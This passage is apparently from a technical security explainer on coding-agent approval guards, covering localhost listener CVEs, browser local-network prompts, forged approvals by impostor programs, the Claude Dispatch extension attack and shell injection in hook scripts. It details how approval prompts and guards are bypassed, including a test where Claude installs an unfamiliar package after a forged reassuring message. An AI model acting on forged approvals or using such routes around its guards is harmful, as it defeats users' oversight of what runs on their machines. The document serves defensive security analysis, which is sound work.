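| MCP software kits (CVE-2025-66414, CVE-2025-66416) | DNS rebinding protection off by default | 7.6 each | 1.24.0 (TypeScript), 1.23.0 (Python) | Disclosed December 2, 2025 |
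| OpenCode (CVE-2026-22812) | Authentication; permissive cross-origin settings | 8.8 | 1.0.216, for websites only | Disclosed January 12, 2026 |
| OpenClaw (ClawJacked) | Limit on password guesses and approval of new devices, both waived for localhost | High, without a number | 2026.2.25 | Disclosed February 26, 2026 |
| Cline Kanban (CVE-2026-44211) | WebSocket origin; authentication | 9.6 or 9.7 | 0.1.66 | Disclosed May 7, 2026 |
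| AutoGen Studio (AutoJack) | Authentication; limits on which programs may start | None | Main branch, before release | Disclosed June 18, 2026 |
| OpenYak (CVE-2026-46409) | Origin; authentication; content label; wildcard cross-origin setting | 9.6 | 1.1.3 | Disclosed August 7, 2026 |

The scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Infosecurity Magazine gives the Cline Kanban flaw a 9.7, while VPNCentral's *Critical Cline AI agent flaw lets websites hijack local developer sessions* reports that GitHub, GitLab and the security company Tenable list it at 9.6. GitHub supplied the scores for MCP Inspector and OpenCode, and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had not added its own.

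OpenCode's flaw received a severity score of 8.8 and OpenYak's received 9.6, although both let a website run shell commands on the user's computer. GCVE's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-46409* (2026) list the components of each score, which are identical except for scope. Scope records whether an attack reaches beyond the authority of the flawed program, and the scorers answered no for OpenCode and yes for OpenYak. The scores differ only because the scorers drew the trust boundary in different places, so the higher score doesn't show that OpenYak's flaw was more dangerous.

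High scores also don't measure how often attackers used these flaws. For OpenCode, GCVE includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from January 13, 2026, the day after disclosure, which listed a proof of concept and no known attacks. We also can't use these ten flaws to estimate what share of local listeners have the problem, because researchers publish only the flaws they find. But Anthropic, Microsoft and several small projects all made versions of the same mistake, so the problem isn't limited to one careless team.

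### What each repair stops

The developers used five kinds of repair, and each keeps out different callers. The table assumes that the developer has implemented the check correctly.

| Repair | Ordinary website | Website using DNS rebinding | Another user's program | Same-account program |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Narrower cross-origin settings | Can't read responses or send JSON requests; simple requests still arrive | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
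| Origin check | Stopped if the request states an origin | Stopped if the request states an origin | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Host check | Not stopped if it addresses localhost directly | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Secret token | Stopped | Stopped, unless the server gives the token to any page that asks | Stopped if the token is in a private file | Not stopped if it can read the token |
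| Server off by default | Stopped until the user turns it on | Stopped until the user turns it on | Stopped until the user turns it on | Stopped until the user turns it on |

The two header checks work only because browsers fill in the headers truthfully. A native program, which runs directly on the computer and not inside a web page, can put any origin or host name in them. Browsers always state an origin when they open a WebSocket but leave it out of some simple requests, so the origin check doesn't cover everything a browser sends. A careful developer makes sure those requests can't change anything.

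A token blocks more callers because it relies on a secret rather than on clients identifying themselves truthfully. Anthropic's fix for the Claude Code extensions stores a token in a local file, and the terminal program presents it when connecting. The file's permissions determine whether other users can read it. VPNCentral lists only origin and host checks as fixes in version 0.1.66 of Cline Kanban. If those were the only additions, websites can no longer connect, but another user's program still can. VPNCentral also found that GitHub's advisory for the main Cline package listed no patched version, so an organisation that searches by package name could miss the fix.

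MCP Inspector's origin check blocks scripts that run under another website's origin, and for those scripts Lumelsky is right that it "mitigates the browser attack vectors completely". An origin check does not stop a foreign script that runs inside the approved origin, as OpenCode's web interface shows. Such a script could probably also use any token that the interface holds. Developers of a local web interface therefore need to be as careful about whose scripts it runs as they would be with a public website, even if only one person opens it.

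Microsoft also restricted which commands a connection can run. AutoGen Studio used to take the command from the web address. Now the developer's interface first registers the command with the server through an authenticated request, and the later connection can refer to it only by a random identifier. This is close to binding an approval to one exact request, since someone who gets hold of the connection can't substitute another command.

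### MCP's rules for local servers

The MCP project warned developers about this danger before any of the ten flaws became public. Since at least March 2025, its specification has required servers that use HTTP to validate the Origin header on every incoming connection, to prevent DNS rebinding. The November 2025 version adds that a server must reject an invalid origin with status 403 (Forbidden).

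The specification also recommends, but does not require, that local servers listen only on localhost and that servers authenticate all connections. In 2025, The Hacker News reported that the company Backslash Security had found hundreds of MCP servers with serious misconfigurations, including some that anyone on the same local network could reach. Listening only on localhost would have helped prevent that access. MCP's separate security guidance recommends pipes for local servers. For those that use HTTP, it suggests a token or a restricted connection such as a socket file.

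So a server can meet every strict requirement and still accept commands from another user's program, because only the origin check is mandatory. The project in effect requires protection from websites but leaves protection from native programs to each developer. On a computer with one user, this would satisfy people who trust programs running under the same account, but it is too weak for a shared computer.

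The official kits didn't apply even the compulsory rule by default until December 2025, more than eight months after it took effect. A developer who built a server in the recommended way could break the rule without knowing it existed. Claude Code's extensions used a WebSocket, which Datadog Security Labs notes is not one of the connection types MCP specifies. The rules also don't apply to a guard that receives Claude Code's HTTP hooks, because hooks don't use MCP, but its developer still has to keep out the same callers.

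### Permission prompts in browsers

Chrome and Firefox now ask the user before a website may connect to local devices or to programs on the same computer. Chrome added its prompt to stop websites from forging requests to routers and similar devices, and from identifying users by probing their local networks (Chrome for Developers, 2025). That source doesn't mention coding agents, but the prompt covers connections to them because it applies to any destination that leads back to the user's own machine. Chrome checks the numeric IP address, so DNS rebinding alone shouldn't bypass the prompt.

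According to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), the prompts replaced an earlier plan for the browser to request permission from the local device. The new approach also protects old or badly written services, because they don't need to support it. But it moves the decision to a person who may not know what is listening on their computer.

Chrome 142 introduced the prompts in October 2025 for ordinary web requests. Chrome 145 separated permission to reach the local network from permission to reach programs on the same machine. WebSockets, the route in four of the table's nine rows, were not restricted until Chrome 147 in spring 2026. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* says the restrictions were extended because local WebSocket connections face many of the same attacks. Chrome Platform Status describes a further change, scheduled for Chrome 154, to cover downloads that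 a site runs in the background. Companies can turn the restrictions off through a temporary policy, which Google's March 2026 notes scheduled for removal in Chrome 152.

Firefox followed in 2026, phasing in the restrictions on desktop computers from version 151 to version 153, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) confirm that version 153, released on July 21, turned the restrictions on for all users. Firefox 154 extended them to WebSockets in August, as Mozilla's *Firefox Beta and Developer Edition Release Notes* (2026) had announced in July. According to CyberInsider, users can allow or block a site temporarily or have Firefox remember the choice.

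Safari was further behind in July 2026. *Widen IPAddressSpace to distinguish loopback from other local addresses* (Gower, 2026) describes preparatory work in WebKit, Safari's engine. The change lets WebKit distinguish the user's own machine from the rest of the local network, because the planned restrictions are more permissive for the user's own machine. If Apple keeps to that plan, Safari may protect a router better than it protects a guard on localhost.

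These dates change how serious some of the flaws look. When Oasis published the Cline flaw on May 7, 2026, an up-to-date Chrome should already have asked the user before letting a public website connect to the Kanban server. Firefox had no such prompt for WebSockets until August. OpenYak's flaw used ordinary web requests, and both browsers already prompted for those when it was disclosed. So NVD's description of an attack that needs no action beyond opening the page no longer fits a current browser with default settings.

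The prompts leave gaps. Chrome's permission covers the whole machine, so if Ana allows a website to contact her printer software on localhost, that website can also try her guard's port. Chrome restricts requests from public websites and from sites on the local network, but a page served from localhost can still contact another localhost server without a prompt. When an agent browses for its user, the protection depends on which browser the agent runs, how the agent's developer has configured that browser, and whether a person or the agent answers the prompt.

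### What same-account trust can still answer

The ten flaws disprove the assumption that any caller on localhost already has the user's powers. OpenClaw's exceptions for local callers depended on that assumption, and so did the decision to start OpenCode's server without authentication. The assumption is easy to confuse with Chromium's argument about hostile software running under the user's account, but the flaws don't contradict that argument because it never covered websites.

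NVD's entry for OpenCode counts access by "any local process" as a vulnerability. That is correct on a shared computer, where OpenCode would have given one user's program the powers of another user. On a computer with one user and no sandboxed apps, a native program that can reach the port can usually run shell commands without OpenCode's help, so supporters of same-account trust can argue that version 1.0.216 fixed the real flaw and the rest was minor.

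AutoJack is harder to reconcile with same-account trust because the agent's browser runs under the user's account and counts as trusted, while the page inside it comes from a stranger. Microsoft concludes that when an agent can both browse the web and communicate with privileged local services, "localhost stops being a trust boundary". It advises running the browsing agent under a different operating-system user or in a container, which OpenClaw's developers also recommend for people who don't trust each other. Same-account trust can accommodate AutoJack this way, but only if users accept that their own agent's browser belongs in a separate account.

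A developer can also keep web pages out without authenticating anyone by not opening a port, as OpenCode's developers eventually decided for ordinary sessions. If a guard has to stay running, it can use a socket file instead, and the developer then only has to keep out native programs.

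## Can another local program forge an approval or pose as the guard?

A native program can forge an approval or pose as the guard if it can reach the channel and the program at the other end doesn't check what it is connected to. Researchers showed this with password managers and other desktop software in 2015 and 2018. In 2026, researchers reported several ways to forge an agent's approvals, mostly through features that let a user answer from a chat application, a web page or a phone.

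### Which side the impostor takes

Whether an impostor has to pose as a client or a server depends on which program listens for connections. With an HTTP hook in Claude Code, the guard listens and the harness connects to it, so an impostor that is listening on the guard's port receives Ana's `npm test` call and can answer "allow". In OpenCode and OpenClaw, the agent's server holds the pending question and the user's application connects to answer it, so a forged approval comes from a program posing as the client.

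| Program that listens | What a false client can do | What a false server can do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The guard, as with an HTTP hook | Ask the guard about a call that the agent never made; the harness doesn't see the answer | Receive the agent's calls and allow or refuse them in the guard's place |
| The agent's server, as in OpenCode and OpenClaw | Answer a pending request in the user's place | Show the user invented requests; the answers never reach the agent |

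A false guard can also read every call the harness sends it and change the commands. Ana's deny and ask rules still limit what it can approve, and Anthropic says a hook's "allow" can't approve some `rm` and `rmdir` commands, which delete files and folders. Users who have put all their rules in the guard and none in the harness are most at risk.

A false request to a genuine guard usually achieves less, because the harness runs nothing in response. It becomes dangerous when the program that asks the user for approval also carries out the action. OpenClaw's Mac application works this way, which is one reason it checks its callers. Without that check, a user could approve a request that no agent had made.

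### Programs that belong to another user

*Man-in-the-Machine* (Bui, Rao and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who has an ordinary account on the victim's computer and no administrator rights. The attacker leaves a program running in the background while the victim works. In an office, the attacker could be a colleague, because companies that manage Windows accounts centrally typically let employees log in to each other's workstations. At home, it could be a relative or a guest. Some attackers could also connect remotely.

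The team looked at three kinds of channel: localhost ports, Windows named pipes and USB connections to security keys. They found 13 vulnerable products.

| Product | Type | Channel | Vulnerable on | Attacker's role |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| RoboForm | Password manager | Port | macOS | False client |
| Dashlane | Password manager | Port | macOS, Windows | False server |
| 1Password | Password manager | Port | macOS | False server |
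| F-Secure Key | Password manager | Port | macOS, Windows | Either |
| Password Boss | Password manager | Named pipe | Windows | Between client and server |
| Sticky Password | Password manager | Port | macOS | Either |
| FIDO U2F key | Hardware token | USB | Windows | Unauthorised user of the key |
| DigiSign | Smart-card software | Port | macOS, Windows, Linux | False client |
| Blizzard's update agent | Game installer | Port | macOS, Windows | False client |
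| Transmission | File sharing | Port | macOS, Windows, Linux | False client |
| Spotify | Music player | Port | macOS, Windows, Linux | False client |
| MySQL | Database | Named pipe | Windows | Between client and server |
| Keybase | Messaging | Named pipe | Windows | False server |

The researchers chose these products as case studies, so the table doesn't show how common such flaws were. But the flaws affected widely used software, including programs whose purpose is to protect secrets.

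Almost all the password managers' developers had tried to authenticate or encrypt the local connection, but none had protected it completely. Bui and colleagues call this attitude ambivalent, because the developers didn't fully trust the channel but rarely took the care they would have taken with a network connection. Developers also often cited to the team security experts who say that defending against local attackers is futile. That argument, which is close to Chromium's about hostile software, doesn't fit this attacker, whose account lacks the victim's powers.

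Several products checked only one side of the connection. Dashlane's application verified that the connecting program was a genuine browser running under the same user, which stopped the team from posing as the client. But Dashlane's browser extension made no effective check on the application, so another user's program could take the application's port first and receive the contents of the pages the victim visited. Likewise, a guard that carefully checks its callers can't protect a harness that has connected to an impostor.

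Sticky Password's extension identified itself by sending a secret key to whatever program held the port. An impostor could collect the key, wait for the real application to return, and use the key to request the victim's passwords. A fixed token in an HTTP hook's header has the same weakness, because the harness also sends it to a program posing as the guard.

The developers of Blizzard's update agent had fixed a DNS rebinding flaw by checking the Host header. Bui and colleagues wrote a native program that supplied the expected header, and the update agent accepted its commands. Spotify's check of the Origin header failed in the same way. These results confirm that header checks keep out web pages but not other users' programs.

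The hardware-token cases most closely resemble an approval prompt. A FIDO U2F key is a USB device that confirms a login when its owner touches a button, but it cannot securely show which login the touch will confirm. On Windows, the team's background program obtained the victim's first touch in every trial and used it to pass the second login check at services such as Facebook and GitHub. Linux and macOS would have denied that program access to the key. With DigiSign, a victim who entered a PIN to sign one document could end up signing the attacker's data instead. Both attacks applied a person's real approval to the wrong request. Binding an approval to one exact command addresses this if the person also sees the command.

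Bui and colleagues reported the flaws to the vendors and believed the vendors had taken steps to prevent the attacks, but the paper doesn't report a retest. A later version of DigiSign's specification was due to require encryption and a single port, but it still left the client unauthenticated. The software is now eight years old, so the study is better evidence about a kind of mistake than about these products today. The team also found cloud-storage programs such as Dropbox tended to protect their local channels more carefully, so the problem has workable solutions.

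### Why private pipes were immune

The attacks depended on a name or address that another program could claim or connect to. Anonymous pipes, which Claude Code uses for command hooks, have no name or address. Neither do socket pairs, which a program creates as two sockets already connected to each other.

The attacker in the 2018 study therefore couldn't pose as either side of a command hook, but an HTTP hook would give that attacker a port to target. This makes the command hook safer on a shared computer when the guard can decide each call by itself. It doesn't protect against a program that can edit the hook's script, but another user normally can't do that.

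Password Boss shows how a developer can lose this advantage. In native messaging, a browser starts a helper program and exchanges messages with it, using anonymous pipes on macOS and Linux and named pipes with random names on Windows. Bui and colleagues considered native messaging immune to their attacks. But Password Boss kept its passwords in a separate desktop application, so the helper had to pass each message through a second named pipe, which any logged-in user could open. Another user's program could read the passwords there.

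A command hook that connects to a desktop window has the same two-part structure. Suppose Ana's hook receives the `npm test` call over its private pipe, then requests a decision from an approval application on a localhost port. Another program could claim that port and send a false approval, which the hook would pass back to Claude Code. A hook that opens its own window avoids this second connection.

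### Two programs under one account

The 2018 results are all compatible with same-account trust, because the attacker there used a different account. *Unauthorized Cross-App Resource Access on MAC OS X and iOS* (Xing, Bai and colleagues, 2015) is harder to reconcile with it. The researchers wrote malicious Mac apps that ran under the victim's own account but inside Apple's sandbox, which let an app read and write only its own folder and some public ones. The apps passed Apple's App Store review, and the researchers removed them as soon as Apple approved them.

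One app claimed 1Password's port before 1Password started. 1Password's browser extension then connected to the impostor and sent it the user's password whenever the user logged in to a website. The attack worked on OS X 10.10 with Chrome, Firefox and Safari. The extension could not find out from the operating system which program it had reached, so only a check that 1Password designed itself could have caught the impostor. The researchers used the same approach to take a login token from Pushbullet, an app that shares notes and files between devices.

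Both apps ran under the same user account, so checking the account at the other end of the connection would not have exposed the impostor. The sandbox blocked the impostor from opening 1Password's folder, leaving it no obvious way to get the passwords except through the port. Chromium's argument assumes that a hostile program running under the user's account can do the damage directly, but a well-confined program can't. The case for trusting programs under the same account is therefore persuasive only when those programs have the account's full powers.

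This applies to coding agents whenever the agent's commands run inside a sandbox but its guard runs outside it. If the sandbox keeps Ana's test script out of her home folder but lets it open localhost ports, the script is in much the same position as the 2015 app. The script loses that route if the sandbox also blocks access to those ports, or if the guard communicates only over a pipe.

Xing and colleagues also scanned 1,612 free Mac apps. Of these, 58 used NSConnection, an Apple system that lets one app call functions inside another. All 58 were open to impersonation because macOS gave neither side a way to identify the other, and the team confirmed the problem by hand in all 20 apps it sampled. The paper's headline figure is that more than 88.6% of the apps using the channels and services it studied were exposed, but this is weak evidence about localhost ports because none of the free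 apps scanned used WebSockets. The evidence about ports comes from a few paid or separately chosen apps.

1Password's security team acknowledged the problem. By 2018, when Bui and colleagues examined the product, its developers had made it harder to pose as the browser extension. The application checked that a connecting program was a genuine browser and belonged to the same user, and both the browser and the application showed a six-digit code for the user to compare. But the user confirmed the match only in the application, so a fake application could skip that step and the Safari extension would still connect to it. Three years earlier, Xing and colleagues had reported that a program could pose as the application to the extension.

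Apple's response was slow in 2015. It told the researchers it needed six months to fix a related flaw in the keychain, its password store, and its first partial fix didn't stop the attack. Bui and colleagues still saw a general trend towards isolating desktop apps from one another, with sandboxes on both Windows and macOS. As that isolation improves, a local channel that accepts any caller becomes a more valuable target, since it may offer a way around the sandbox.

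### Approval services with several clients

According to GCVE's record, "any local process" could exploit OpenCode's flaw. An intruder did not need to forge an approval. OpenClaw is a better example for studying forged approvals because it treats the right to approve as a separate permission.

When a command needs approval, OpenClaw's gateway sends the request to its operator clients, such as the web interface and the Mac application, and one of them returns the answer. OpenClaw treats every caller authenticated to the gateway as a trusted operator. This is convenient for someone who moves between a laptop and a phone, but unless finer permissions work properly, the gateway's login has to keep out everyone who shouldn't approve commands.

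According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28473*, an OpenClaw client with permission to send messages could once approve or deny pending commands through the chat, even if its owner had withheld the approvals permission. The gateway was another confused deputy, this time within the approval system, because it handled the chat command with its own internal privileges instead of applying the client's limits. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.2.

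GCVE's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) explains that the flaw mainly matters where several clients are deliberately given different permissions, and that single-operator installations are typically less affected. That is fair if the operator controls every client. However, a single operator may also connect a program that should be allowed to send messages but not approve commands, and the flaw removed that restriction.

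A more serious OpenClaw flaw let an authenticated client skip the approval step. Averlon's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* gives it the maximum severity score of 10, because the client could run any command on computers connected to the gateway. The attacker first needed a credential, such as a leaked token, so gateway authentication reduced the number of possible attackers. But it couldn't make up for a missing check on what an authenticated client could do.

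### Approvals that arrive by chat

Claude Code can send its permission prompts to Telegram, Discord or another messaging service, so Ana can answer from her phone. Claude Code starts a bridge program on her computer and communicates with it over pipes. The bridge forwards the prompt and returns her reply. The local side of this channel has no open address that another program could connect to, but the bridge has to identify the sender of each message that arrives from the chat service.

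According to Anthropic's *Channels reference*, the terminal prompt stays open while the remote one is pending, and Claude Code applies whichever answer arrives first. An approval from the chat can therefore take effect while a user at the terminal is still reading a suspicious command.

Each prompt carries a request identifier of five lowercase letters, and Claude Code ignores a reply unless its identifier matches an open request. The identifiers leave out the letter l, which people could misread on a phone, so the number of possible values is

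25⁵ = 9,765,625.

A sender who can't see the prompt is unlikely to guess the right identifier. But the bridge normally includes the identifier in the message, so everyone who can read the message knows it. The identifier keeps an old or misdirected answer from approving the wrong call, but it doesn't show that Ana sent the answer.

Anthropic therefore tells developers to turn on relayed approvals only if the bridge authenticates the sender, "because anyone who can reply through your channel can approve or deny tool use". The bridge must check the individual sender, because checking only the chat room would admit every member of the group. Anthropic says the channel plugins it has approved keep a list of permitted senders and silently drop messages from everyone else. To join the Telegram or Discord list, Ana messages the bot, receives a code and confirms it in her Claude Code session.

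Anthropic's longer code example is much less strict. It listens on a localhost port and recognises the sender by a name in a request header, which any local program could supply. According to a comment in the code, a real bridge would check the user's identity with the messaging platform. Developers who copy the example without adding that check would have a local listener that accepts forged approvals.

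Relaying a prompt can also hide part of the command. Claude Code gives the bridge the model's description and the first 200 characters of the arguments, and the bridge decides how much of this to show. Anthropic limits the possible damage by making a remote approval cover only the current call and by showing the dialogs that ask whether to trust a project or a new MCP server only in the local terminal.

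OpenClaw's equivalent feature grants more power, because a chat reply can approve a command permanently. On Discord and Telegram, only people on an approver list may answer approval requests. On Slack, Microsoft Teams and similar services, anyone who can send the agent commands in a conversation can normally also approve requests from that conversation.

GitLab's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's typed approval commands on Discord ignored the approver list in early 2026, so people outside the list could settle pending requests. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-wv26-j37q-2g7p* (2026) described a narrower mistake on Slack, where users allowed to approve shell commands could also approve plugin actions. In both cases, OpenClaw correctly identified who was answering but applied the wrong rule, so stronger authentication alone would not have helped.

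### The Claude Dispatch flaw

Dispatch lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, an agent on their computer. In November 2026, *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman's report for the security company Forever Security, showed that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on the claude.ai website. A browser extension with permission to run scripts on that site could therefore give Claude instructions as if it were the user.

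Claude still asked for permission before acting, but the prompts appeared in the web page the extension controlled, so the extension could answer them. In the test, Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package but went ahead after a reassuring message that seemed to come from the user. The package opened the Calculator app, a harmless way to show that outside code had run.

The extension couldn't run programs on the computer by itself, but it could through Dispatch. In this respect the attack resembled the website attacks on localhost, although Dispatch connects devices over the internet. Dispatch had authenticated the session correctly, but as Weizman argues, a valid login doesn't prove that the user approved any particular command. The designers of a guard that accepts approvals through a web page have to consider every extension that can control the page. Alternatively, the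 guard could ask for confirmation somewhere the extension can't reach, such as a window belonging to the desktop application.

The test used one computer. Weizman argues that an extension on a home computer could also reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account. This follows from how Dispatch connects devices, but the researchers didn't demonstrate it. They also claim that Claude Code's Remote Control and Cowork sessions allow the same attack, but they didn't publish a test of that.

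The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) gives the researchers' account of Anthropic's response. The researchers reported the flaw on May 14. Five days later, Anthropic agreed that it was real but closed the report because an internal review had already found the same problem. On October 13, Anthropic told them that it planned to retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. In early November, the researchers said the flaw could still be exploited.

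Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* says that Dispatch is closed to new users but that existing users "can keep using it for now". The page warns that instructions from a phone can trigger actions on the computer that are hard to undo. It tells users to know how to disconnect quickly but, as The Hacker News points out, doesn't explain how. The researchers advise people who don't need the cross-device feature to turn it off, and everyone else to review their browser extensions and paired devices.

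Anthropic is more cautious about the agent's own tasks. Its guide to Dispatch says that when Dispatch starts a coding task in a folder that Cowork can reach, the task ignores the hooks and permission rules stored in that folder, because "a Cowork task could have changed them". This follows the reasoning of guard separation, since one agent task shouldn't set the rules for another. But if Ana had installed her guard only in the settings of the `shop` folder, such a task would ignore it.

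A second company found a similar weakness in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports Manifold Security's claim that another extension could simulate a click on claude.ai and start any of nine prepared tasks. Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had made the click. According to Techlicious' *Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extension Read Gmail*, Anthropic closed Manifold's report because an internal one already covered the problem, and the attack still worked when the article appeared.

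Anthropic gave a different reason for rejecting a report about Cowork's sandbox in March 2026, saying that the attacker would already need to run code on the user's machine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). Both decisions are consistent with same-account trust. A browser extension lacks the user's full permissions, so its attack on Dispatch counted as a valid flaw, while an attack by a program already running on the computer did not. A sandboxed program like the one in the 2015 study would be harder to classify under that rule.

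### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have repeatedly shown that forging an approval works, but there is very little evidence that anyone has done it to a real user's agent. The Dispatch researchers reported no real attacks. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-28473* gives CISA's exploitation status as "none" for the OpenClaw flaw that let clients approve without permission. The 2015 and 2018 studies were laboratory demonstrations that did not involve AI agents.

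This absence is only weak reassurance, because some attacks could go unnoticed. If a log records "approved" but not which client answered, a forged approval looks the same as the user's own. However, an attacker who already runs programs with the user's full permissions rarely needs to forge anything.

Scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days, fit the second explanation. OpenCode's flaw let an attacker run commands without involving an approval, and GCVE listed it at about 16.5% in October 2026, higher than roughly 97% of the flaws the system scores. Exploit Intel lists OpenClaw's approval flaw at 0.05%. These are forecasts for only two flaws, and the products differ in many other ways.

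## Can text from the agent become a command inside a hook?

Text from the agent can become a command if a hook puts it where a shell reads it as code. The JSON that a command hook receives does not run by itself, but part of it can run if the hook extracts a value, such as a file name, and uses it to build a command. Someone who can influence what the agent writes could then run code through the hook without connecting to it.

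### One file name passed in four ways

String interpolation inserts a value into a text template. A shell splits a line of text into words and runs the command they describe. If a hook interpolates a file name from the agent into a command line, the shell processes the completed line. It cannot distinguish the agent's text from the hook author's, so it applies its rules for spaces and punctuation to both.

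Suppose Ana's agent edits a file called `Ana's notes.txt`. Her hook passes the name to `check-file`, an imaginary guard that expects one file name.

| Method | What the author writes | What `check-file` receives |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Text pasted into the command | `check-file {name}` | Nothing, because the shell reports an error and doesn't start it |
| Unquoted variable | `check-file $NAME` | Two arguments, `Ana's` and `notes.txt` |
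| Quoted variable | `check-file "$NAME"` | One argument, `Ana's notes.txt` |
| Direct argument list | `["check-file", name]` | One argument, `Ana's notes.txt` |

When the name is pasted into the command, the shell treats the apostrophe as an opening quotation mark and never finds the closing one. This only causes an error, but other punctuation ends one command and begins another, so a maliciously chosen name could add a command. Putting quotation marks around the pasted name isn't a reliable fix, because the name can contain the same mark and close the quotation early.

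A variable is safer because the shell works out the structure of the command before it inserts the value, so nothing in the value can start a new command. But without quotation marks, the usual Unix shells still split the value at spaces and expand wildcards such as `*`. If a path contains a space, `check-file` would look for two files that don't exist, and a carelessly written guard might find nothing wrong and approve the edit.

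A direct argument list avoids the shell altogether. The hook asks the operating system to start `check-file` and hands over each argument separately.

Even an argument that arrives intact can cause trouble, because many programs treat anything that begins with a hyphen as an option. Anthropic says that Claude Code can run commands such as `find` and `git` without a prompt when they only read files, but that it requires approval if they contain an unquoted wildcard, because the wildcard could expand to a flag like `-delete`. A hook's author has to guard against the same problem in file names that the agent chose.

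### Shell form and exec form

Claude Code can start a command hook in either of two ways. In shell form, the settings contain one string, which Claude Code gives to a shell. On macOS and Linux that shell is `sh`, and on Windows it is Git Bash or, if Git Bash is missing, PowerShell. In exec form, the settings also contain a list called `args`, and Claude Code starts the program directly:

```json
{
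  "type": "command",
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/check-command.js"]
}
```

Claude Code replaces the placeholder with the path of the project folder. If Ana had named the folder `Ana's shop`, the apostrophe and space would reach `node` unchanged. Anthropic recommends exec form for any hook that uses such a placeholder. For shell form, it recommends putting double quotation marks around the placeholder. Shell form is still useful for hooks that need shell features, such as sending one program's output to another.

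Exec form protects only the launch of the hook. If the hook launches a Bash script, that script still has to handle the agent's text safely. Anthropic advises writing `"$VAR"` instead of `$VAR` in such scripts, validating all input, and checking file paths for `..`, which refers to the parent folder and can lead out of the project.

A plugin's hooks can also refer to settings that its user supplies, such as the web address to which it should send notifications. Until July 2026, Claude Code substituted these values into shell-form commands. An ordinary web address can contain `&`, which a shell interprets as the end of a command to run in the background, so even a harmless setting could break a hook.

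Version 2.1.207 stopped the substitution. A shell-form plugin hook that refers to a user setting in this way now fails with an error. Its author can switch to exec form or read the value from an environment variable, a named value that Claude Code supplies when it starts the hook. NewReleases' *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207*, a copy of the release notes, calls the change a "shell-injection fix". Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) notes that the hardening broke some existing plugins, which then needed edits.

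The same release stopped Claude Code from reading plugin settings from a project's own settings file. Before that, a repository could use this file to supply the value that a plugin inserted into its command. Either this change or the ban on substitution would have prevented that on its own, but the ban also protects against bad values from other sources.

Another kind of hook calls a tool on an MCP server. If the hook's settings specify it, Claude Code itself fills in an argument for that tool with text from the agent's call, such as the path of the edited file. The argument doesn't pass through a shell on its way to the server, but the server's developer could still make the same mistake by building a command from it.

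Careful quoting passes the exact command to the guard but doesn't show what the command will do. Anthropic says that permission patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. For example, a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses misses a command that puts an option before the address. A guard that searches for forbidden text has the same weakness. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command or when the command exceeds 10,000 characters. A small guard can similarly refuse any command it can't parse.

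### The same mistake in GitHub Actions

GitHub has warned about this mistake for years in GitHub Actions, its service for running a project's tests and other jobs automatically. A GitHub Actions script can contain an expression that stands for, say, the title of a proposed code change. GitHub's *Script injections* explains that the service replaces the expression with its value before the shell reads the script. Anyone who can propose a change can therefore write a title that the shell treats as code. Branch names and email addresses are less obvious sources of the same problem.

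GitHub (2023) recommended putting the untrusted value in an environment variable and having the script read it from there. The documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, calls this the best practice. Anthropic offered plugin authors the same fix three years after GitHub's recommendation, so developers of agent tools had a well-known precedent.

Text can also become a command without a shell if another interpreter evaluates it. GitHub Security Lab describes an automated job that used the text of a comment as a template for lodash, a JavaScript library. If a comment contained `{{ 1 + 1 }}`, lodash would evaluate the sum instead of displaying the text. Because lodash templates can run any JavaScript, a stranger could have used a comment to run code on the machine doing the job. Someone who writes a hook without a shell still has to check whether anything else in the hook evaluates text.

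Claude Code itself once had a flaw of this kind. At startup, it built a shell command that included the email address from the repository's Git configuration. According to OSV's *GHSA-j4h9-wv2m-wrf7* (2025), a malicious address could make Claude Code run commands before the user had decided whether to trust the folder. NVIDIA's AI Red Team reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.105 by stopping Claude Code from running commands built from untrusted configuration.

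That flaw was in the harness's own startup code, not in a hook. Advisory databases are a poor guide to how often hooks have the problem, because many hooks are private scripts on one person's computer, and nobody publishes advisories for those.

### Quotation marks in the guard's answer

A hook's author can make the same mistake on the way back. Suppose Ana's guard refuses a call and includes the refused command in its reason. If the script builds the JSON by joining strings, a command that contains quotation marks produces this:

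```
"permissionDecisionReason": "Blocked: git commit -m "Fix cart""
```

In JSON, a quotation mark ends a string, so the reason stops before the word "Fix" and the rest is invalid. If the hook exits with status 0, Claude Code can't parse the answer and treats it as an error that doesn't block the call. The commit can then go ahead despite the refusal, unless Ana has configured the hook to block on failure. An ordinary commit message is enough to cause this. Text written as an attack could also add fields to the answer or change the decision.

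A JSON encoder prevents this by marking each special character as part of the text:

```
"permissionDecisionReason": "Blocked: git commit -m \"Fix cart\""
```

Anthropic's examples use `jq`, a command-line JSON program, to encode text this way. A Python or JavaScript guard can use its language's standard encoder. If a guard only needs to refuse a call, it is safer for the script to exit with status 2 and print the reason as ordinary text on its error output, because status 2 blocks the call even if the script has also printed broken JSON.

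### When the guard is a language model

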